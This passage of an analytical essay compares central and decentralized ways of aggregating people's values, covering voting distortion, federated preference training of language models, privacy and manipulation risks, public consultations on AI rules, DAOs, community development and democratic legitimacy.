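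Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris also asked whether a better second stage could fix the problem. In the original model, the option that wins the most districts wins overall. They proved that no other rule without randomness makes the worst case grow more slowly. It still grows with *mk* when districts have information on how strongly people feel, and with *m²k* when they have only rankings. The *mk* result assumes that a district chooses an option whenever all its members like it best.

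Lotteries can do better. In one simple version, each district draws one of its residents at random and puts forward that person's favorite option. A second draw then picks a district with probability proportional to its size. Each resident has the same chance of deciding as in a single lottery for everyone, so the districts make no difference. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris proved that this holds for a family of lotteries, including ones that sometimes pick a person's second or third choice.

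In the five energy districts, such a lottery would choose A with 60% probability and B with 40%. The expected average is 36.2 points per resident, much better than the 20.4 from the district vote, which always chooses A. But with the joke ratings, lotteries had distortions of 1.13 to 1.17, worse than ordinary voting with or without districts. People's tastes were similar enough that ordinary voting rarely picked a joke much worse than the best one, while a lottery often picked a mediocre joke. A municipality would also have to explain to its residents why it chose its energy policy by lottery.

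### Eight groups and one energy policy

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer eight groups for Súdwest-Fryslân, and these groups rank the energy policies differently. Unless the municipality can adopt different policies in different areas, it has to choose one. Someone must then combine the eight rankings, and the method has no rule for doing this.

| Group | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
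| 1 | Residents generate their own energy | Large-scale generation in a few places |
| 2 | The market decides | Municipality leads; residents generate (tied) |
| 3 | Supply the Netherlands | All others except storage (tied) |
| 4 | Municipality leads; few places; storage; supply the Netherlands (tied) | Residents generate their own energy |
| 5 | Municipality leads; residents generate (tied) | The market decides |
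| 6 | Few places; storage (tied) | Supply the Netherlands |
| 7 | The market decides | Municipality leads; few places; storage (tied) |
| 8 | Supply the Netherlands | Residents generate their own energy |

Suppose each group has one vote and splits it equally between policies tied for first place. The policy of becoming the sustainable energy supplier for the Netherlands wins with 2.25 votes, ahead of leaving matters to the market with 2. It also wins if each group gives 5 points to its first choice, 4 to its second and so on, sharing points in a tie. Yet residents gave this policy fewer than 5 of their 100 points on average. They gave an average of 29 points to letting the municipality take the lead, which shares fourth place when each group has one vote and comes third when groups give points by rank.

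Part of this reversal may come from giving every group the same vote, regardless of its size. Errors in estimating people's values may also contribute, because the rankings come from the groups' agreed value systems and not from the points that members gave. Comparing each group's ranking with its members' own points would help show which explanation matters more.

Weighting the groups by size would be more reasonable but could change the outcome. If one group contained more than half the residents, its first choice would win, and each of the six policies ranks first or ties for first in at least one group. Even with eight groups of equal size, the upper bounds on distortion for six options are 25 under range voting and 217 under plurality.

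The municipality could avoid some of this loss by merging the groups' value systems instead of counting their first choices. In the friends example, if Friend 1 is in one group and the other three are in another, the groups' shared safety scores are 7 and 2.50. If the second stage weights each group by its members' total sensitivity (1.56 for Friend 1's group and 11.07 for the other), the merged score is 3.05, the same score the four would have reached in a single group. If the groups count equally, the merged score is 4.75, and Friend 1 has as much influence as the other three together.

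So merging either cancels the effect of the grouping or changes how much each person counts. A municipality might have good reasons to change that, such as protecting a small group with strong needs. It would then be choosing weights, as the organizers of a central aggregation do, even though the process seemed not to require this choice.

The eight groups can still be useful before the second step, because they show that every policy comes last or ties for last in at least one group. A single averaged value system would hide this. Officials who saw it could look for a seventh policy, or ask what would make storage acceptable to group 7, the only group that ranks it joint last.

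## Does keeping values local protect privacy and prevent manipulation?

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also argue that decentralization protects privacy. A central system stores everyone's sensitive data on one server, which attackers can break into. A decentralized one spreads the data over a network and shares it only with neighbors when necessary. They consider this especially useful in defense and medicine. How much it protects people depends on what the messages contain. The messages in their own method reveal more than those in a federated system, even though a federated system has a server.

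### Training a language model on each group's scores

In *PluralLLM*, each group trains its own copy of the preference-predicting program and sends the server only the program's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The server averages them, giving more weight to groups with more data, and sends the result back for another round of training.

The researchers compared this with training the same program on pooled data. On groups that neither version had seen, the federated version's predictions were about 4% better and about equally fair. It also came close to its final performance after 634 rounds, compared with 1,180 for the pooled version, which the researchers call 46% faster. But each federated round included six passes of local training and each pooled round only one, so using fewer rounds did not reduce the computation.

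The server needs a rule for merging the scores these programs give a language model's answers. In December 2025, Srewa and colleagues compared several rules on a task in which the model ranks a survey question's possible answers. In the runs that trained the model to match each group's ranking position by position, plain averaging gave an average score of 0.58 and a worst-group score of 0.47. Counting only the least satisfied group gave 0.53 and 0.44, so it did worse even for the group it was meant to help. An adaptive rule, which gives more weight to groups with low past scores, gave 0.61 and 0.45.

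*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) refined the adaptive rule and tested it on three small models and two surveys, one of many countries and the other of groups within the United States. A group whose running score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight. Once the groups' scores are nearly equal, the server goes back to plain averaging. The table shows two of the ranking results.

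| Rule | Gemma, countries: average, worst group | Llama, US groups: average, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 0.461, 0.434 | 0.364, 0.231 |
| Plain average | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.270 |
| Least satisfied group only | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.434, 0.294 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.511, 0.461 | 0.499, 0.285 |

The US column shows the trade-off most clearly. Counting only the least satisfied group helps that group most but lowers the average, while the adaptive rule gets the best average and most of that group's gain. However, the adaptive rule did worse when the smallest model, Qwen, predicted how US groups divide their answers, averaging 0.780 against 0.823 for the rule that counts only the least satisfied group.

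Srewa and colleagues report that adaptive weights improve the worst group's score by up to 28% over averaging, which matches the rise from 0.359 to 0.461 in the countries column. The gain over the original model is only 6%, because training with plain averaging had lowered the worst-off country's score. The scores measure agreement with the small program's predictions of each group's opinions, so errors in those predictions affect the scores.

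A central system with pooled data could use any of these rules. Federation affects who sees the data, and it protects the raw data better than the opinions that data reflects.

### What a server learns without seeing the data

*Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) tested a malicious server that receives only scores during the final stage of training. The server did little better than chance at inferring from the scores whether particular examples were in a client's private data. It also did poorly at rebuilding training images from the few model updates that clients send at an earlier stage.

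That is good evidence that scores hide individual records. But when a system combines values, the opinion itself may be private, and the scores are meant to reveal it. A server that sends a group two answers about divorce and compares the scores learns which answer the group prefers. This hardly matters when the group is a country, because pollsters already publish national opinions, but it matters more when each client is one person.

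Systems that adapt to each client may need to know even more. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave half of their clients data about helpfulness and the other half data about harmlessness. With ten clients and the Gemma model, their personalized method beat an untrained baseline in 73% of comparisons on helpfulness and 96% on harmlessness. For a method that trains one model for everyone, the rates were 52% and 83%.

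Each client sends the server a 256-byte summary of its preferences every round. The server uses the summaries to sort clients into clusters and passes the summaries on to other clients. The raw comparisons stay local, but the server can tell which cluster a client belongs to. If clients disagree about politics or religion, they might consider their cluster the most sensitive fact about them.

### What the peer-to-peer agents tell each other

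In the method of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, an agent's first message to its neighbors reveals all of its person's original scores and weights. Agents also have to compare value systems to find out whether these are close enough for them to link, so even agents that never link may have to disclose their value systems.

If 876 residents' agents ran the method as in the case studies, with every agent able to reach every other, each agent could end up with the value systems of the other 875. A central server would hold one copy of each value system. The experiments did not create this privacy risk for anyone, because the researchers simulated all the agents.

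A sparser network reduces direct exposure, but agents can still work out the values of people they never hear from. Suppose the four friends are connected in a line, so that Friend 1 exchanges messages only with Friend 2. They average their safety scores for the private car (7, 3, 3 and 1) by moving each score a quarter of the way toward each neighbor's score in every round. Friend 1 knows this rule and the shape of the network.

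| Message from Friend 2 | Score in the message | What Friend 1 can work out |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | Friend 2's original score is 3 |
| Second | 4 | Friend 3's original score is 3 |
| Third | 4.125 | Friend 4's original score is 1 |

After the second message, Friend 1 knows how much he influenced Friend 2's score, so the rest must have come from Friend 3. The third message reveals Friend 4's score in the same way. The 2026 method's pull toward original values wouldn't stop him, because the pull is zero in the first update and he can calculate Friend 2's later pull from Friend 2's first message.

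*Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) turns this reasoning into a general attack. Each message is an equation whose unknowns are the private values, and attackers who follow all the rules can collect equations until they can solve them. In one example, two cooperating attackers recover the values of all but two people after three rounds. Attackers who know the network can predict, before it starts running, whose values will leak. A network that changes over time, like the 2026 method's, may leak more because attackers encounter more neighbors.

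Studies of model training disagree about which design leaks more. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, found that peer-to-peer training has no security advantage over federated training and lets any user attempt attacks that otherwise only the server could. One reason is that a federated server returns a blend of everyone's updates, while a peer's message mostly reflects that peer and a few neighbors. *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* (2024), however, found that decentralized training generally leaks less in practical scenarios. The answer may depend on whether people worry more about one powerful server or many curious neighbors. In the 2026 method, neighbors receive the values directly, so they don't need an attack to learn them.

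### What noise and secure computation would cost

Agents could protect their values by adding random noise before sending them. Differential privacy, the standard measure of this protection, limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any set of messages. Tallapragada, Nozari and Cortés (2015) proved in *Differentially Private Average Consensus* that agents with this protection can't be guaranteed to reach the exact average. For the kind of algorithm they studied, adding noise once, to the starting values, gives the most accurate result.

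The table gives the typical error in each average if one person's data can change any probability by a factor of at most 2.7. In the second row, everyone gives their exact values to a trusted central server, which adds noise only to the published averages.

| Who adds the noise | 4 friends, one score from 1 to 7 | 876 residents, one score from 1 to 7 | 876 residents, 30 entries from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
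| Each agent | 4.2 | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| A trusted server | 2.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Noise makes the friends' result useless either way. With 876 people, a single score stays fairly accurate, but a whole decision matrix becomes unusable if each agent adds its own noise. The noise has to hide all 30 entries at once, and the resulting error of 1.4 is larger than the entire 0-to-1 scale. It would also make the grouping useless, because two residents with identical matrices would typically appear more than 300 units apart, while the average distance among all residents was 2.47.

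Better methods narrow the accuracy gap between decentralized systems and those with a trusted server. *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* (2025) coordinates the noise that agents add so that most of it cancels out in the average, and achieves accuracy comparable to a trusted server's. The privacy protection depends on enough exchanges between honest agents. In *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (2025), Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues note that when training models, privacy protection still often seems to reduce accuracy more in decentralized systems than in central ones. They attribute part of this difference to overly cautious estimates of how much private information the messages reveal, and offer tighter estimates and a better algorithm.

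Secure aggregation avoids the loss of accuracy by using cryptography to let several parties learn the sum of their numbers without seeing each other's numbers. El Mrini and colleagues warn that if each agent ran it with its neighbors in every round, it would require a lot of computation and many messages. Many values would still leak, because the sums are also equations that can be used to work out individual values. Pasquini and colleagues found that decentralized training can match the privacy of federated training only with a fully connected network and resource-intensive aggregation, which cancel the practical advantages of having no server.

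Secure aggregation suits a central program better. For a fixed group, each score in the 2026 method's agreement depends only on the sum of the members' sensitivities and the sum of their scores weighted by sensitivity. A server could learn those two totals without learning anything about any one resident. For a single agreement, this could protect residents better than the peer-to-peer method does now. Forming the groups privately is harder because it requires comparing individuals.

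### How Friend 1 can get the private car

Keeping values private also makes false ones harder to detect. Friend 1 prefers the private car on every value, but honest agents with wide confidence bounds choose car sharing. The table shows three ways he could change that outcome.

| What Friend 1 does | Private car's safety score | Total, private car | Total, car sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 3.05 | 3.4 | **4.5** |
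| Reports a safety weight of 0.8 instead of 0.2 | 5.62 | **4.8** | 3.1 |
| Adds one fake agent with his own values | 3.49 | **4.1** | 3.8 |
| Never updates | 7 | **7.0** | 1.0 |

The false weight works because Friend 1 counts sixteen times as much on safety with a weight of 0.8 as with 0.2. But he also has to cut his weights on power and tradition from 0.4 to 0.1 each, which more than halves his influence on those scores. The private car's score falls from 3.7 to 3.2 on power and from 3.5 to 2.6 on tradition.

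His loss of influence on the other values matters little, because the lie also raises the group's shared weight on safety from 0.42 to 0.68, so those values count for less. Friend 4 could respond by claiming a safety weight of 0.8 too, which would bring the safety score back down to 3.86, but then the result would depend on who exaggerates most.

The same lie would work on a central program that maximized the same utilities, so decentralization isn't the cause. In the central method of Lera-Leri and colleagues, the organizer sets each person's influence. A false safety weight would still affect the shared priorities, but not the safety score.

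Confidence bounds offer some protection against manipulation. Friend 1's decision matrix is 8.1 units away from the nearest friend's, so with a bound below 8.1 he would have nobody to influence. He could get around this by reporting a more moderate matrix, but he would then be arguing for a more moderate result.

The adaptive rule in *APPA* gives groups a different incentive, which is to understate their scores. A group that subtracts 0.1 from all its scores keeps the same order of preference but looks less satisfied, so its weight relative to the other groups rises to roughly 2.7 times what it was. This works only while the adaptive weights are active, but in the ranking tests the groups' scores never became equal enough to switch those weights off. The server can't check the scores because the data behind them stay with the group.

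### Rules that make lying pointless

Some rules, such as taking the median, remove the reward for exaggerating. Friend 2 thinks the private car deserves a 3 for safety, but the average of the friends' scores is 3.5. If he reports 1 instead, the average falls to the 3 he wants. The median is already 3, so the same lie could only move it away from his real opinion. Friend 1 can't raise the median by exaggerating either, because his score is already above it.

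The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that when a group chooses the median of its members' reported preferences, no member can get a result they like better by misreporting their own. This holds when everyone has one preferred point and likes results less the further they are from it, whether a server or a network of agents computes the median.

The protection fails if people can choose their own influence. In a median that used the 2026 method's sensitivities as weights, Friend 1's false safety weight would give him more than half the total weight, and the median would change to 7. The protection also covers only one score at a time, so someone who mainly cares about which option wins might still gain by misreporting elsewhere in the value system.

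The same problem arises in training language models. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that when an existing method trains a model centrally on several people's ratings, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the rater pretends to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about.

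Removing every incentive for raters to lie can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, a method that never rewards lying must in effect either obey one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. With ten raters, it may achieve only a tenth of the best possible welfare in the worst case. They avoid this limit by assuming that the system can adjust each feature of its behavior independently. A cautious version of the median then gives raters little to gain from lying, and it approaches the best result as the numbers of raters and ratings grow.

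### Servers, stubborn agents and fake residents

A single breach of a central server can expose every resident's values, unless secure aggregation has kept them off the server. A biased operator can also change *p*, reduce someone's influence or leave people out, and residents who see only the final result can't easily tell. Publishing all the value systems would let anyone repeat the calculation, but everyone would lose their privacy.

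In a peer-to-peer network, one agent can control the result by ignoring the update rule. If Friend 1's agent always sends his original values, the other three agents keep moving toward them. With a constant step size of 0.05, the pull toward their own values would hold their safety scores between about 3.0 and 3.9. But the 2026 method shrinks the step size over time, which weakens that pull until all three scores drift to his score of 7. The same happens to every other score and weight. The shrinking step size guarantees agreement, but it also gives an agent that never updates complete control over any group that stays linked to it.

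Other agents can detect this only if they know a lot about each other. In a fully connected network with no privacy, they could repeat Friend 1's update and see that he broke the rule. In a sparse network, they don't know what his other neighbors sent him, so they can't be sure. Checking the final agreement against each person's original values would at least let people leave if someone had moved it outside their range.

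Fake agents threaten both designs. Adding one fake copy of Friend 1 is enough to make the private car win, although a simple vote would still choose car sharing by three to two. The median safety score would stay at 3 with one fake copy but rise to 7 with three.

Fake agents can also exploit confidence bounds. With a bound of 2.5, agents at 1 and 7 would never link, but someone who adds fake agents at 3 and 5 can connect them and bring all four to 4, a result that neither real person would accept. Someone therefore has to check that each agent represents a different resident. A municipality could do this with its population register, but residents would then depend on a central authority to take part in a decentralized process.

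## Does decentralization bring more people into the decision?

People who call a process "more participatory" may mean that it counts more people, that more people actively take part in it, or that more people influence which questions it addresses. A municipality could use a population register to find out which residents are entitled to an agent, but not how many would use one or how much they could do with it.

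People are counted if their values enter the calculation, even if they don't know it. They take part if they act during the process, such as by voting, arguing or deciding how far their agent may concede. They shape the agenda if they affect which values, options and questions the process considers. In the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation, everyone who divided points among the options took part, but only the 45 citizens who helped develop those options shaped the agenda.

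The case studies by Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues reused existing survey data, so the people surveyed were counted but did not take part. Residents would be taking part if they set their own agents' confidence bounds, but the studies can't show how many would bother, or which ones.

### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

Language models are an extreme case of using people's input without involving them in decisions. Developers train the models on huge numbers of people's writing, but those people have no meaningful say in how the models behave, as Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Collective Constitutional AI*. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, tried to give some of them a say by asking 1,002 US adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles that Anthropic would then train a model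 to follow.

The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements. After casting 30 votes, they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. This was a centralized process, with one platform and one company training the model, yet its participants had far more influence over the agenda than the residents behind the 876 Dutch agents.

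The organizers still made many choices, including who could take part. They matched the sample to the adult population on age, gender, income and region. But they screened out people who hadn't recently read about or discussed generative AI, because participants in earlier trials had submitted confused or off-topic statements. The researchers cite a March 2023 survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the screening may have excluded a large minority whom chatbots would also affect.

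The organizers also wrote the first 21 statements as examples, and the Collective Intelligence Project removed statements it considered duplicate, hateful, nonsensical or irrelevant, leaving 275. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a new constitution couldn't give a model the means to do so. This is true, but the statement also expressed a view about what AI should be for, and other participants might have wanted to vote on it.

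Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. Each statement's score was the share who agreed in one group multiplied by the share who agreed in the other, and statements that scored at least 0.723 were then selected. That cutoff gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. Since neither share can be more than 1, a statement needed at least 72.3% agreement in both groups, however small one of them was. For example, if all 900 members of one group and 70 of the 100 members of the other support a statement, it has 97% support overall but fails with a score of 0.70.

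This rule protects small groups from being outvoted, but it also removes the questions that divide people most. One statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither got enough support from both groups, so the constitution left out both. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between accepted principles.

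About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. To test the effect of these differences, the researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's refused to answer.

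On political survey questions, the public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar than the other model's to the answers of Americans of every political leaning. The researchers think this was because it more often declined to give opinions. Participants may have wanted that, since many had asked for impartiality. But the tests didn't directly measure how well either model followed its constitution.

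Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the project as research and says that Claude relied on a constitution curated by employees at the time. The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists as its authors five named people, several Claude models and many other contributors. Anthropic has since turned to invited experts for advice on Claude's values. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which Anthropic hopes might inform the constitution. These people may understand moral questions better than a random sample of Americans would, but the public can't choose them.

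### More people, fewer ways to set the agenda

AI companies have since consulted more people or people in more countries. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey about its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews that an AI program held with Claude users, and Anthropic (2026) published the first results of the Anthropic Public Record, a series of opinion surveys.

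| Exercise | Who took part | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 US adults familiar with generative AI | Propose principles and vote on each other's |
| Model Spec survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English | Rank answers to prompts chosen by OpenAI and write criteria for a good answer |
| Interviews, December 2025 | About 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Describe their hopes and fears in their own words |
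| Public Record survey, November and December 2025 | 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI | Choose from lists, such as 17 hopes and 20 possible harms |

The Public Record survey had about fifty times as many participants as the public constitution, but its respondents couldn't propose or vote on rules for Claude. The survey is good evidence of what Americans think, including about who should decide. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 43% for independent experts.

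The Model Spec survey influenced the rules more directly. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI turned some disagreements into proposed changes and decided which to adopt through an internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI adopted a change on political content for a broad audience but held back proposals on erotica and on political content tailored to particular people.

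OpenAI was cautious because participants had judged single conversations without considering wider risks such as large-scale political manipulation. The concern is sensible, but the company could have explained the risk to the participants and asked them again. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with them, so some may not reflect what they meant.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a data set, made public in January 2026, of about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Some criteria were prepared in advance, and participants wrote the others. Unlike Polis users, they never saw what other participants had written, so someone with a good idea had no way to win support for it.

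The scoring formula also tends to favor the prepared criteria. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A participant's own criterion has one rater, so it scores half as high as a prepared one with the same average rating and 16 raters. People may rate their own ideas more highly, which would offset some of this disadvantage.

Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the longer version was to include relevant Islamic context, and another was to leave out religious commentary unless the user wanted it. The shorter version includes neither. The two versions predicted people's preferences about equally well in a test with 982 participants, who chose the higher-scoring answer a little over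 60% of the time. But Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in the group.

### Who shows up to spend a city's money?

In participatory budgeting, residents can usually propose projects as well as vote on them, so they can shape the agenda, at least within a limited budget. Abia and colleagues report more than 10,000 such processes worldwide in 2021.

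Even a successful participatory budget involves a small minority of residents. In Paris, 137,622 people took part in 2023, about 6.5% of the population. The sums are often small too. New York's participatory budget that year was $30 million out of a city budget of $106 billion, or about three cents of every $100. Some studies suggest that participants tend to be wealthier than other residents, though Abia and colleagues say this needs more research.

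Marc Serramia and colleagues have proposed a method to correct for the absence of people who don't vote. It considers both the participants' votes and an aggregated value system that represents the whole society. Abia and colleagues report that it can find a set of projects that is almost the best possible for the participants' priorities and also largely satisfies nonvoters.

Adjusting the vote to reflect absent residents' estimated values counts more people without getting any more of them to take part. This is easiest to do centrally, because the organizers need an estimate of the whole population's values, for instance from a representative survey, and have to decide how much weight to give it against the votes. If the estimate is wrong about the absent residents, the adjustment could make the result less fair to them. But a decent estimate is probably better than letting 6.5% of residents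 decide for everyone.

### Organizations that vote with tokens

Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) are the closest real-world test of whether decentralized technology gets people involved. They run on blockchains, which are shared digital records that no single party controls, and programs carry out many of their decisions automatically. Members vote with tradable tokens, usually one vote per token. Many DAOs manage financial services, so their votes can move large sums of money.

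*Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that turnout in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) is low. One study found that turnout had fallen over time, with only 1% to 2% of eligible voters taking part in the most recent votes it covered. Another found an average turnout of 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in traditional corporations. In Uniswap and Compound, two large DAOs, voters used less than 10% of the tokens on average, so inactive small holders don't fully explain the low turnout.

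The 6.3% figure is close to the turnout in Paris, although one is a share of token holders and the other a share of all residents. A larger difference is that token holders can buy more votes. In a study of 342 DAOs, voters who each had more than 5% of the voting power on a proposal together controlled 76.2% of it. This gives small holders little reason to read a technical proposal. Malone expected people to be more motivated when they make their own decisions, but that motivation may be weak when each person has so little effect on a shared one.

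Insiders have an advantage in some DAOs. Another study looked at 872 DAOs and found that in 7.54% of them, owners, developers and other contributors had enough voting power on average to decide alone. They may still have had considerable influence in the rest. There is also evidence that people who managed proposals traded on inside information, earning 9.5% more than the market.

Because tokens are for sale, an outsider can also buy control. In 2024, a large investor known as Humpy gathered enough Compound tokens to pass a proposal that, according to Balietti and colleagues, sent 30% of the organization's reserves to a vault Humpy controlled. Many members saw this as an attack, although Humpy had used the organization's voting procedure.

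DAOs can attract wide participation when people already share a goal. ConstitutionDAO, for example, raised more than $40 million in days from thousands of people who wanted to buy a rare copy of the US Constitution and put it on public display. It lost the auction and refunded the contributors. Because the contributors agreed on what they wanted, this is better evidence that decentralized technology can raise money quickly than that it can involve people in resolving disagreements.

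### If an AI agent votes for you, have you taken part?

AI agents could vote on behalf of people who don't have time to do it themselves. Balietti and colleagues suggest that an agent could watch for relevant proposals and either alert its user or vote according to preferences the user set in advance. This could bring turnout close to 100%, but it would mostly increase the number of people whose votes are counted. How much those people participated in the decision would depend on whether they had thought about their preferences and checked how the agent used them.

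*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial of an agent that read past DAO proposals and decided how it would have voted. The paper reports strong agreement between the agent's choices and the actual votes on 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs. But the agent didn't represent any particular member. It was told to choose the option that would maximize the organization's long-term growth, and a member might care more about something else.

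The agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because the agent's information included the mood of forum discussions, voting patterns, and changes in token prices up to three days before and after the voting period. With information about which way people are leaning, an agent should be able to agree with them fairly easily.

One of the study's measures also weights agreement by voting power. If one investor holds 60% of the votes on a proposal and the agent makes the same choice, the agent scores at least 60% even if every other voter disagrees. The researchers therefore also compare the agent with the majority of individual voters. Neither comparison shows whether the agent would vote as a particular absent member would want, and absent members may differ from those who vote.

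### What happened when villages got to decide

Development aid offers much more evidence about who takes part when decisions become local. Over a decade, the World Bank put almost $85 billion into local participation, believing that involving communities would connect aid more closely to the people it was meant for. In *Localizing Development*, Mansuri and Rao (2013) reviewed almost 500 studies of two approaches: projects that communities help manage, and transfers of money and authority to local governments. Both raise the question of who will take part, although neither resembles agents exchanging messages.

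Mansuri and Rao distinguish "organic" participation, which civic groups start themselves, from "induced" participation, which governments or donors set up. Their review is about the induced kind. A municipality that gave every resident a software agent would also be inducing participation.

Participants tended to be wealthier, better educated, higher in social status and better connected politically than people who stayed away, and they were more likely to be male. One likely reason is that a poor person gives up more by spending a day at a meeting. The poor also often benefited less, because spending typically followed the preferences of local elites. This problem, known as elite capture, was worse in places that were remote, poor or very unequal, or where few people could read.

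Project rules sometimes added to the problem. Requiring communities to pay part of the cost tended to exclude the poorest, and making them compete for funding could exclude the weakest communities. Large sums could attract better-off people who then crowded out others. Many people took part for the money, and the groups they formed tended to dissolve when it ran out.

The few studies of facilitators, who help communities work out what they want, found that facilitators strongly influenced the answers. People often said what they thought the facilitator wanted to hear. A program that interviewed residents to fill in their decision matrices might have a similar effect.

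Elected local governments did better, in that their spending seemed to match local needs more closely and shifted toward disadvantaged people, although this depended on whether politicians had an electoral incentive to do so and whether higher levels of government monitored them. India reserves some village council seats and council presidencies for women and disadvantaged groups, which made politicians more responsive to those groups. People who had held a reserved seat were also more likely to run for an unreserved one later.

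Involving communities also appeared to improve the projects and services they received. A few studies found that local infrastructure projects run with community involvement were better built and managed than similar ones run by government departments. The agencies behind the community projects had supervised construction closely, budgeted for maintenance and provided training. In health care, community groups had almost no effect by themselves, but combining them with trained staff or better clinics achieved more than the added staff or better clinics did alone.

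People also tended to be more satisfied with decisions they had taken part in, even when their participation didn't change the outcome, but this doesn't show whether satisfaction makes a decision legitimate.

### Are these faults of design?

Defenders of decentralization can reply that these failures come from poor design. A DAO doesn't have to give each token a vote, and an aid project doesn't have to demand money from poor villagers. Mansuri and Rao's review partly supports this. Some carefully designed projects seemed to limit capture, and reserving council seats brought in people who had been left out.

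But many of the successful designs relied on a strong central authority. Mansuri and Rao conclude that local participation seems to increase the need for effective central institutions, because local people need someone to audit accounts, enforce their rights and step in when powerful neighbors take over. Quotas also work best when a law keeps them in place long enough to change people's attitudes. A DAO that wanted to give each person one vote would have to verify its members' identities, which is difficult when they can remain anonymous.

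The same defense applies to centralized processes. OpenAI could let participants choose some of the prompts and vote on the final changes, and Anthropic could ask the public to settle the conflicts that its formula left out. If good design can fix the problem in either approach, knowing which one a system uses doesn't help much in predicting how many people will take part. Recruitment, how hard it is to take part, and what participants are allowed to change probably matter more than where a program does the calculations.

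A fair test would invite similar residents to help decide the same question, half through a central program and half through agents that negotiate with each other. Both groups would have the same information and the same power over the options, and organizers could compare who took part and who dropped out. The agents might attract and keep more people if residents liked setting their own limits on concessions, but they might do worse because choosing a confidence bound is harder than dividing 100 points among six policies. Residents who found it too confusing would probably keep the default, so whoever set the default would decide how far those residents' agents could concede.

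## Does decentralization make the result more legitimate?

Súdwest-Fryslân's energy policy binds every resident, including those who wanted a different one. If the policy is legitimate, the way the municipality chose it gives those residents a reason to accept it. People who call decentralized methods more democratic probably mean something like this kind of legitimacy. High participation wouldn't be enough to establish legitimacy, because a process can involve many people and still be rigged.

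### Three grounds for accepting a decision

*Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) describes two kinds of legitimacy that could give people a moral duty to obey a decision they disagree with. A decision has input legitimacy if it comes from the real preferences of the people it binds. It has output legitimacy if it serves their common interest, for example by solving a problem they couldn't solve individually.

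Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), adds "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on the process between input and output. A process has this legitimacy if it works properly, is open and inclusive, and holds the people running it accountable. Schmidt thinks a good process rarely makes up for bad policies or minimal participation, but a corrupt or biased one can discredit a decision even when many people took part and the results were good.

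These grounds can conflict. Scharpf rates consensus highest on input legitimacy, since people who have consented can't complain that they were wronged. But when preferences conflict, the search for consensus can block every effective solution. Centralization tends to have the opposite strengths. Its defenders usually point to results, but a uniform policy fits people's preferences less well the more those preferences differ. However, Scharpf is writing about moving decisions to a government that covers a larger territory, and running a program on one server doesn't do that. Súdwest-Fryslân has a single energy policy whether its residents' values are combined on one server or across a network.

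Legitimacy can also mean simply that people accept a decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses the word this way and gives the example of social media, which billions of people found useful without accepting its authority. Surveys can measure acceptance, but people might accept a result because someone told them the process was decentralized, without knowing who set its rules.

### The argument for decentralization

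Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues don't spell out why decentralized methods would be more democratic. A reasonable version of the argument goes like this:

1. Everyone affected by a decision should have an equal say in it.
2. A central aggregator gives its operator extra power over the outcome.
3. Decentralizing the aggregation removes that power.
4. Therefore, decentralized aggregation produces more legitimate results.

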